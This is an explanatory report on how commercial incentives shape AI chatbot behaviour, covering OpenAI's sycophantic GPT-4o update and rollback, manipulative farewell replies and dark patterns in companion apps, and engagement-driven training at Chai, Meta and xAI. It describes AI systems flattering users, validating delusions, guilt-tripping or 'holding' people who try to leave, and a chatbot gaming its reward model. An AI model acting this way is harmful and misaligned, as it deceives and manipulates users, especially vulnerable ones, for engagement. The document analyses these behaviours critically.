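None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec told the model not to be sycophantic. It also had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy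 in 2022, so it was already possible to measure the problem.

Engineers had made many candidates for the April update, each in a slightly different way, and the company narrowed them to the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. One candidate, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

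HH did less well in the vibe check. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were more worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. The difference still matters because it bears on whether OpenAI's tests failed to detect the problem or the company chose to release the model after hearing about it.

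OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the GPT-4o update because of its testers' subjective doubts, even though the test results were good. It said it released the update because users had responded well, and called this "the wrong call". It didn't mention that users had also come back more often, which is known only from employees' accounts.

Some later accounts go further, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which states as fact that management approved the release to prioritize engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more careful and write that performance metrics won out over vibes. Those metrics included which answers people preferred, which managers could sincerely have taken as a sign of quality. It is fair to infer that higher return rates helped the case for releasing HH, but none of the employees'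 accounts shows that an executive chose flattery to get them.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on April 24 and finished on April 25. In that day's release notes, OpenAI listed better decisions about what to remember, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, but did not mention the new reward signal. Altman announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

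Users quickly began to complain and make jokes. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A developer can rewrite these in minutes, without new training. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman posted on the afternoon of Tuesday, April 29, that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully reach paying users later that day.

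OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, attributed the misleading A/B test to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users can enjoy praise at first and find it irritating after many repetitions. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the employees' claim that HH brought people back daily, since returning is a slower measure than pressing thumbs-up. Most users may have liked HH all along, while a vocal minority didn't. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters give figures that would settle this.

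If HH brought people back more often, OpenAI gave up some usage by withdrawing it. This is only weak evidence against the capital-accumulation account, because many people online were mocking the product by then, and keeping it would also have hurt OpenAI.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. In its March 27 notes, OpenAI had described a model that felt more intuitive and collaborative, followed instructions better and wrote better code.

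GG was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman complained on X had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI told the public that GG gave "more balanced responses", which was probably true compared with HH, but the default model for hundreds of millions of people was again one that Altman thought was too sycophantic.

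Here OpenAI accepted some sycophancy to keep a more capable model. A developer racing for capability would do that, and so would a business whose customers pay for coding help. The decision is hard to explain if OpenAI cared only about keeping people talking.

The trouble had started before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. The four days of HH were the most visible part of the problem, but families who later sued OpenAI over GPT-4o generally complained about much longer periods of use.

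In May, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behavior could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else. It admitted that it had underestimated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI declared an internal "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and put more resources into the problem.

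A smaller incident suggests that OpenAI could reverse an update without public ridicule prompting it. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The problem wasn't sycophancy, though, and OpenAI gave no sign that the withdrawn version had been especially popular.

### A less agreeable model

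OpenAI's first full attempt to correct the sycophancy was GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025. After the rollback, the company had relied on a new system prompt to make the remaining version of GPT-4o less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does. When training GPT-5, the company therefore scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal.

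In the invented example, this is like subtracting a penalty from the flattering answer's score. A penalty of 0.5 reduces its total to 5.5 + 2w, so it scores higher than the candid answer only when w is above 0.5, rather than 0.4. At w = 0.45, the candid answer again scores higher, 6.65 to 6.40. The developer can keep learning from users' approval and still discourage the worst way of getting it.

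On OpenAI's fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, not HH, so even the version that remained after the rollback had a lot of room for improvement. Some caution is needed because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, and a model can learn to do well on such a score without changing as much in other ways. The results with real users are more reassuring, but they are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself.

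The correction was evidently possible, and it reached users a little over three months after the rollback. That would be slow for a change that takes a week, but the correction may have needed a new model, for which three months is quick. The timing therefore doesn't show that OpenAI delayed the correction to keep usage high.

Many users hated GPT-5. They found it cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, but within days Altman agreed to keep it for paying customers. He wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). He added that the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

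OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming for creative projects, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. People who were attached to GPT-4o now had to pay to keep talking to it, which is close to the lock-in that the capital-accumulation account predicts. But OpenAI had meant to remove the model and changed its mind only after a protest, so this was probably not a plan to exploit lonely people.

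### "Healthy engagement"

OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it still treats users coming back as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

OpenAI had made a fuller case in August 2025, three days before it released GPT-5. It argued that its goals match its users' goals, since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for the long term. It had also begun reminding users to take breaks during long sessions, which a company trying to maximize time spent would be unlikely to do. The argument also makes economic sense for a company that charges a flat monthly fee.

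HH is a problem for this position because, if the employees are right, people returned more often to a version that OpenAI soon judged to be bad for them. Return rates would then be an unreliable sign that ChatGPT is useful, at least when versions differ in how much they flatter people. OpenAI also had a warning from its study with MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. It has since changed how it uses feedback and says it is trying to measure long-term usefulness, which would be a better target if OpenAI can measure it.

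### Code Orange

In October 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT safer while worrying that it wasn't popular enough. On October 3, it updated GPT-5 to recognize people in distress and guide them toward help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts contributed to this work, which led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Later that month, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

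The same month, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to the whole company. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Google's Gemini app had recently overtaken ChatGPT for a time at the top of the app store, after its image generator became a hit.

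Most companies with an app have a target for daily users, and OpenAI could have met its own without flattery, through faster answers or better search. The message is important because, if the employees described it accurately, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, connected a safety improvement with weaker appeal to users and treated the weaker appeal as urgent. The capital-accumulation account predicts that a company in this situation will weaken a safety fix.

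The evidence that OpenAI then did so is mixed. In mid-October, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and he announced that ChatGPT would become friendlier and later allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November. Its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) advertised the standard version as "warmer" and explained that users wanted an AI that was enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. Users could also choose among several personalities, including professional, friendly, candid and quirky.

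In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's product work, defended giving users a choice of personalities. Simo wrote that a technology company normally wants everyone to have the same experience, but that this makes little sense for a personality because no single default can suit everyone. This is a good argument for someone who wants a blunt editor at work and a gentler tone at home, but it is weaker for someone in a fragile state, who may pick the version that agrees with them most.

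Warmth also isn't the same as sycophancy. A good doctor can be kind while giving bad news. OpenAI's spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that the company balances users' feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. GPT-5.1's friendlier tone doesn't by itself show that the fix was weakened. The model would also have to agree with people more when they were wrong.

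### Code red

In the December "code red" over competition from Google, Altman told staff that the top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", the source of GPT-4o's success. He gave topping LM Arena as an example of what he wanted. Schechner and colleagues took this to mean more training on users' choices, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

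Using approval data again may well be safe. In the invented example, the size of the weight caused the trouble, and a developer with a good test for sycophancy can stop before the threshold. OpenAI had no such test in April but had one by December. However, it was returning to this method under pressure to catch up, which is when a company is most tempted to accept a good result and ignore a tester's doubts.

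Schechner and colleagues also describe an old disagreement at OpenAI. Simo and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had pushed for more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers prioritized reasoning models that might lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that can outthink people at almost all tasks. Those models were slower and often no better for everyday jobs like writing an email. Altman's order to pause side projects for eight weeks favored ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflict, saying the company plans to distribute the benefits of such AI through wide use of its tools.

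LM Arena makes it harder to tell whether a company wants to look like the leader in capability or to gain more users. A high rank there supports a claim to have the best model, but the rank comes from people voting for the answers they like. A company with either aim can train on what people prefer, and the memo would look much the same in both cases.

Other decisions look more like an ordinary race. OpenAI's executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it further, and the company released the model in December. Fortune reported that the projects Altman postponed included the company's advertising plans. A business that needed money immediately might have gone ahead with those plans, although it makes sense to fix a product before selling ads in it.

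The instruction about user signals is more informative than the phrase "code red", which shouldn't carry much weight by itself. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared several code reds before to focus people on a single goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

### The end of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that its newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed. The company wanted to concentrate on the models that most people used.

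The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's following. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so most users couldn't have chosen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the group several times larger. Some of these people begged Altman to save the model, and others tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o was still available. Business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until April 3.

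OpenAI accepted some anger from loyal, paying users when it retired GPT-4o, but this is only weak evidence against the capital-accumulation account. Those users were a tiny part of its business, the company was already facing lawsuits over the model, and it gave low use as the reason without mentioning harm.

### ChatGPT's tone in 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner through 2026, but not always in the same direction. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational in January, then made the model's answers "more measured and grounded" in February. On March 3, an update to GPT-5.3 cut unnecessary caveats that could interrupt a conversation. In May, the new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, became more accurate and more personal. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that these changes could increase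 people's reliance on it.

In January, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning on its standard and light settings because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. More reasoning can produce better answers to hard questions, so the company gave up some ability for speed. That is a sensible trade for most everyday questions, and users who wanted more reasoning could still select it. It is also what one would expect from a business that cares what its customers enjoy using.

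The clearest example in the other direction came on March 16, when OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3's answers, such as endings that promised the user something they would "never believe". Lines like these give people a reason to send another message, and a company that wanted the longest possible conversations would probably have kept them. But they were also annoying, which gives a company worried about losing subscribers a reason to remove them. The next month, Bloomberg relayed a report that OpenAI was still struggling with subscriber losses.

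In August 2026, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec to clarify how a model should handle a user's false or unsupported premises, where sycophancy often begins. That month, it ran its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use ChatGPT that way. It also published its first tests designed specifically for teenagers.

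## How do companion apps keep people talking?

Most people open ChatGPT or Claude to get something done, and some end up treating it as a friend. On companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai, the friendship is the product, so the company has more to lose when someone stops talking.

### What users pay for

Most of these apps are free to start using. Replika and its competitor Kindroid charge for better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content, according to Eom and colleagues. Character.AI, which parents have sued over harm to their children, charges for memory, faster replies, newer models and chats without ads. Many apps also sell a virtual currency that users can spend on pictures or on gifts for the character.

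Advertising brings in money from people who never subscribe. Character.AI began showing ads from brands such as Yelp and Webtoon in 2024, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra reports that the app had 20 million monthly users in early 2024, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, and estimates its annual revenue at about $30 million. If the user and revenue figures describe the same period, each user brought in about $1.50 a year. Every message also uses computing power, and Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that the service handles over a billion queries a day. Replika has far fewer users but earns more from each one, because it relies more on subscriptions.

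Chai (2025) announced that since January 2024 its daily users had grown from 800,000 to 2 million, its average session from 60 to 90 minutes, and its annualized revenue from $20 million to $40 million. Revenue per daily user therefore fell from $25 to $20 a year even as sessions got longer. In a July 2026 press release, Chai (2026) claimed over $100 million in annual revenue with a team of about 15. These are the company's own figures, and they aren't always consistent. In 2023 Irvine and colleagues wrote that the app had "millions" of daily users, but a timeline on Chai's website puts the number at about 500,000 that October.

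Companion apps struggle to keep users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* describes apps with sessions as long as those of games, but many users eventually leave. Users also have many alternatives. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022.

Simple arithmetic shows why churn worries these companies so much. If each subscriber pays p a month and a fraction c of subscribers cancels every month, the average subscriber brings in

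p / c

before leaving. Suppose an app charges $10 a month and spends $45 on advertising to win each subscriber. If 25% cancel every month, the average subscriber pays $40 in total and the company loses $5 on each one, even before it pays for computing. If 20% cancel, the average subscriber pays $50 and the company gains $5. At the higher rate of churn, growing faster only loses money faster.

### What happens when someone says goodbye

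Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors studied the moment when people try to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software by searching real conversations for 60 phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The figure was about 12% both for Flourish, a wellness app, and for an earlier experiment in which 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. Companion apps therefore often receive a signal that a user is about to leave, especially from their most engaged users.

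The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a stock goodbye and recorded the app's reply, repeating this 200 times per app. Their abstract describes these as "1,200 real farewells", which is a little misleading because only the apps' replies were real. Two of the researchers read every reply and judged whether it was manipulative.

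PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish never did, and the headline average of 37% excludes it.

Three experiments followed. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five manipulative lines that the researchers took from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in a chat from a fictional company and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

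| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
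| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(Another 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiments left out. Some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The widely quoted rise of "up to 14×" is the increase from 0.23 to 3.60 messages after Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing. That figure makes the effect sound more dramatic than it was, partly because a polite goodbye leaves almost nothing to answer. People stayed 82 seconds longer, and anyone who wanted to hear what Jessie had to say had to write back at least once.

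The researchers asked people how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, then tested statistically which feelings accounted for the extra use. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint. Anger led people to send more messages after all five tactics but not to stay longer, probably because they wrote a quick retort and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra use. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to go. Some were rude, like the participant who told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol", but many were polite, even when Jessie had just written that it was grabbing their arm.

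In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It doesn't seem to need much of a relationship to work, though even fifteen minutes is very little time to form one.

The risk to the company depended heavily on the tactic. Replies in which the app claimed to need the user or described holding them back made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The hint had none of these effects. A company that tracked only time in the app would gain from all five tactics, but one that also tracked cancellations would probably drop the clingy replies and keep the hint, which people resent least and which holds them longest. The experiments can't confirm this, because they measured what people said they would do with an imaginary app, not whether anyone came back the next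 day.

It is also unclear from this evidence whether the companies wanted these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, from a developer's instructions or from neither. Language models learn from fiction, where characters often beg each other to stay. The evidence for the advertising theory is mixed. PolyBuzz and Talkie carry ads and had the highest rates, but Chai also carries ads and had the lowest rate of the five, even though it openly trains its models for engagement. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies.

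### Rewards, levels and paid memories

Much of the pressure to return to a companion app comes from outside the conversation. Rauh and colleagues audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. They started with a list of more than 130 apps, kept those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customize a character, and chose the five with the most users. One researcher followed a script in each app to sign up, try the free features, buy currency and a subscription, and follow the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Two people independently marked up recordings of everything after sign-up.

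They counted 276 dark patterns across the five apps. Many were sales tricks that could appear in any app, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Others depend on the relationship:

- Linky, Paradot and Replika track the user's relationship with a character in levels, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy".
- Paradot tells users that their character is forming memories, then asks them to upgrade when they try to read them.
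- Replika's character keeps a "diary" of what it did while the user was away, and some entries seem to invite the user to disclose more.
- Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency for opening the app each day, and Linky puts the gift on the subscription screen.

When a researcher wrote that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's character asked the researcher not to go and said it would miss them "deeply". These were single messages, but they are consistent with the farewell study.

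The virtual currency also creates mild lock-in, since users tend to have leftover coins that they can spend only by coming back. Linky goes furthest, with slot machines and random card draws. Nomi has no games, levels or shops and focuses on one continuing relationship, which is roughly what the capital-accumulation account predicts for an app that depends on renewals. But Nomi is only one app, and Replika has levels and daily gifts even though it also relies on subscriptions.

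The number 276 isn't very reliable because it depends on what annotators consider manipulative. They disagreed about 23 of the cases, often about whether an ordinary marketing device was manipulative. The researchers also define a dark pattern by its effect on the user, regardless of what the designer intended, so the audit is good evidence of what the apps contain but weaker evidence of why. The daily gifts come closest to showing a motive, because it is hard to think of a reason to reward people for opening an app other than to get them to open it.

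### Training on whether users write back

Chai's early work shows the motive directly. In their 2023 trials, Irvine and colleagues used the reward model to pick replies for GPT-J, a tiny chatbot by today's standards. They had trained GPT-J further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland.

Training on what users did lengthened conversations far more than training on what they said they liked. With 12 million examples, a model that predicted whether the conversation would continue made conversations 51% longer. One that predicted whether users would ask for a different reply made them 21% longer. A model trained to pick out replies that would earn four stars, the top rating, made them only about 1% longer, which could easily have been chance. Part of the reason is that 84% of all ratings were four stars, so a top rating was little help in telling better replies from worse ones.

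Using ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times larger added about 5. Every conversation supplies more training examples, so an app with many users has an advantage that a newcomer can't simply buy.

Retention took longer to change. The gap in retention between users with and without a reward model kept widening over the thirty days, which suggests that the method slowed the rate at which people left. The paper is an unfinished draft (one result reads "a further X% improvement"), so its exact numbers may be unreliable.

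According to Chai's timeline, the company went on to train the chatbot itself in May 2023, using reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". A follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), calls user engagement the "main objective function". Chai credits later training methods with engagement gains of 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. In November 2025 it began work on larger models with the stated goal of increasing revenue and screen time, and it reports that both rose by 25% the next month. In 2026, according to a company release on Simplify's *Chai Research*, another round of reinforcement learning raised day-30 retention by 4%.

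Chai has treated capability as a means to an end. It moved to a larger model in April 2023 because it thought greater depth would improve retention, and by 2026 it was testing models from other companies, including DeepSeek and Google. This fits the capital-accumulation account very well. But Chai isn't trying to build the most capable AI, so we can't learn much from it about the companies that are.

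Training for retention isn't always a bad sign. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes using a model to predict, from a finished conversation, whether a user of the mental-health chatbot Ash will return. The paper argues that people can't benefit from support they have stopped using, and cites evidence that heavier users of Ash improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. That is a fair point, but people who are getting better may also be more willing to continue.

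### Meta and MiniMax

Meta trains frontier models and has used much the same method as Chai. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper says that Meta's models, unlike those built to do well on public benchmarks, are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics".

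Meta tracked two of these metrics in week-long A/B tests. "Breadth" is how regularly people used the characters, averaged over everyone in the test group. "Depth" is the total amount of use among those who used them. Trained annotators provided the main reward signal by comparing how engaging replies were. Meta also predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to choose training examples.

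Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the July 2024 launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta also trained the model to send unrequested pictures when it predicted they would liven up a conversation.

On messages from real users, the reward model scored replies from the eighth version, V12, above its predecessor's 71% of the time. But engagement breadth barely moved, and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model but didn't please people. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It made this change to protect engagement, so the change doesn't show whether users were better off.

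Meta checked each version for safety before release, and the characters became much better at following their creators' instructions. Meta tested them on mathematics and coding only to make sure they performed solidly, and Nie and colleagues say they weren't aiming for the best scores. So a frontier developer spent more than a year of skilled work and a good deal of computing power on engagement, without meaning to advance the frontier. The capital-accumulation account predicts such work if it is profitable, while race models make no prediction about it. The paper doesn't report what Meta earned from the characters.

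Most of the paper's authors now belong to Meta Superintelligence Labs, but most of the work took place before Meta created that lab in mid-2025. Their current affiliation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Meta took staff away from its most ambitious research.

Meta has also looked at retention when training its general assistant, Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared several kinds of feedback and found that "love" reactions were most strongly linked to whether a new user was still active in the second week. The researchers chose these reactions as their training signal partly for that reason. They also noticed that people tended to "love" encouraging and positive replies.

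MiniMax, a Chinese company that trains its own large models, is behind Talkie, one of the two apps with the most manipulative goodbyes.

### xAI's companions

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with the leading AI labs, and its stated purpose was to speed up scientific discovery. In July 2025 it added companions to its chatbot, Grok. The best known is Ani, an anime-style woman in a short black dress. Euronews (2025) reported that the company was also hiring an engineer to work on "waifus", a Japanese term for fictional characters who become romantic partners.

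*AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, describes how the companions worked that winter. Users raised their relationship level by spending time with a character and doing things it "liked", and unlocked clothing for it by keeping up a streak. The characters sent notifications inviting users to continue, sometimes in the middle of a sexual scene, and compared themselves with users' real friends. Paying subscribers got more access to the characters.

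Most of what is known about xAI's reasons comes from the Washington Post. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network, some of whom spoke anonymously. They report that after Musk left his government post in the spring of 2025, he pressed staff to make Grok more popular and championed a new metric, "user active seconds", in meeting after meeting. The evidence is stronger for some of their claims than for others:

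| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Musk promoted "user active seconds" | Two unnamed people |
| The AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| xAI stopped telling staff to skip sexual material when training Grok | Two or three unnamed people |
| Staff had to agree to work with sexual content | Two former employees and a copy of the waiver |
| xAI instructed Ani to be jealous and possessive | Source code that the Post obtained and verified |

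Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Post's detailed request for comment. Dodds, who summarized the story for the Independent in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, also asked xAI for comment and printed no reply. Dodds writes that Musk reportedly told engineers to lean into sexual features. The Post describes pressure to increase use and a company that embraced sexual material, but it doesn't report such an order.

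The claim about the metric is plausible because Musk had already used a similar one in public. In January 2024 he posted a graph of the total seconds people spent on X, which averaged about 361 billion (Robison, 2024, in Fortune). Time spent matters to X because it sells advertising, but it is an odder target for a chatbot that charges a flat fee. One explanation is that xAI wanted to look popular. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that AI companies are trying to show that their user bases are growing and that they might have something people will pay for.

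xAI's source code is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. xAI instructed Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and another companion to create a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". If a conversation stalled, a companion was supposed to add a question or a story. Someone at xAI wrote these instructions, so the behavior can't be attributed to drift.

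The small safety team is harder to interpret, because a developer in a hurry to catch up would neglect such a team, but so would a company that cared only about its number of users. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons, and according to the Post, rivals had dozens of people doing similar work. xAI advertised for more safety staff after a scandal in January 2026, when Grok produced sexualized images of real women and, by one estimate, thousands that appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok and that it refuses illegal requests.

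The companions don't seem to have succeeded. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that they drew less engagement than xAI expected, which frustrated Musk. Grok did reach the top ten of Apple's free apps in January, but that was during the image scandal, and the extra attention apparently didn't lead to more subscriptions. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a survey of more than 260,000 Americans who use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% said they paid for Grok, compared with 0.173% a year earlier. By August the company, now called SpaceXAI, had bought the coding tool Cursor and released Grok 4.6. In *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, Hall (2026) thought the company was trying to repair Grok's reputation.

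## Does training on human approval teach models to manipulate?

Developers would like to reward a model for helping people, but they can't observe that directly, so they often reward approval instead. Approval usually goes along with being helped, but people also approve of answers that are false or that leave them worse off a month later. A model trained on approval learns to do whatever earns it, and flattery or made-up answers sometimes earn more approval than the truth.

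### How training magnifies a small difference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealized training they study, an answer that had probability p before training ends up with a probability proportional to

p × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pushes toward high rewards.

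This can matter a lot in the invented business-plan example, where raising the weight on approval from 0.35 to 0.45 turned a 0.25-point lead for the candid answer into an equal lead for the flattering one. Suppose the model flatters people 20% of the time before training:

| Strength of training (β) | Flattery when candor leads by 0.25 | Flattery when flattery leads by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
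| 4 | 8% | 40% |
| 8 | 3% | 65% |
| 12 | 1% | 83% |

More training makes the model more honest in one column and more flattering in the other, so strong optimization isn't harmful in itself. It magnifies whatever the reward favors. It also needs something to work on, and a model that almost never flatters anyone will change much less. (The real mathematics is a little messier, because a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can tip strong training toward flattery even if candid answers score better on average.)

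Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, and had a model write 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Drafting more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made the result more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

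### Do people really prefer agreement?

Researchers suspected early on that human raters contributed to sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and a user's tentative wrong guess could lower the assistants' accuracy by up to 27%. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

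To look for the cause, the researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons between two answers and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers. When the researchers optimized answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The common summary that human feedback makes models sycophantic therefore overstates the original result.

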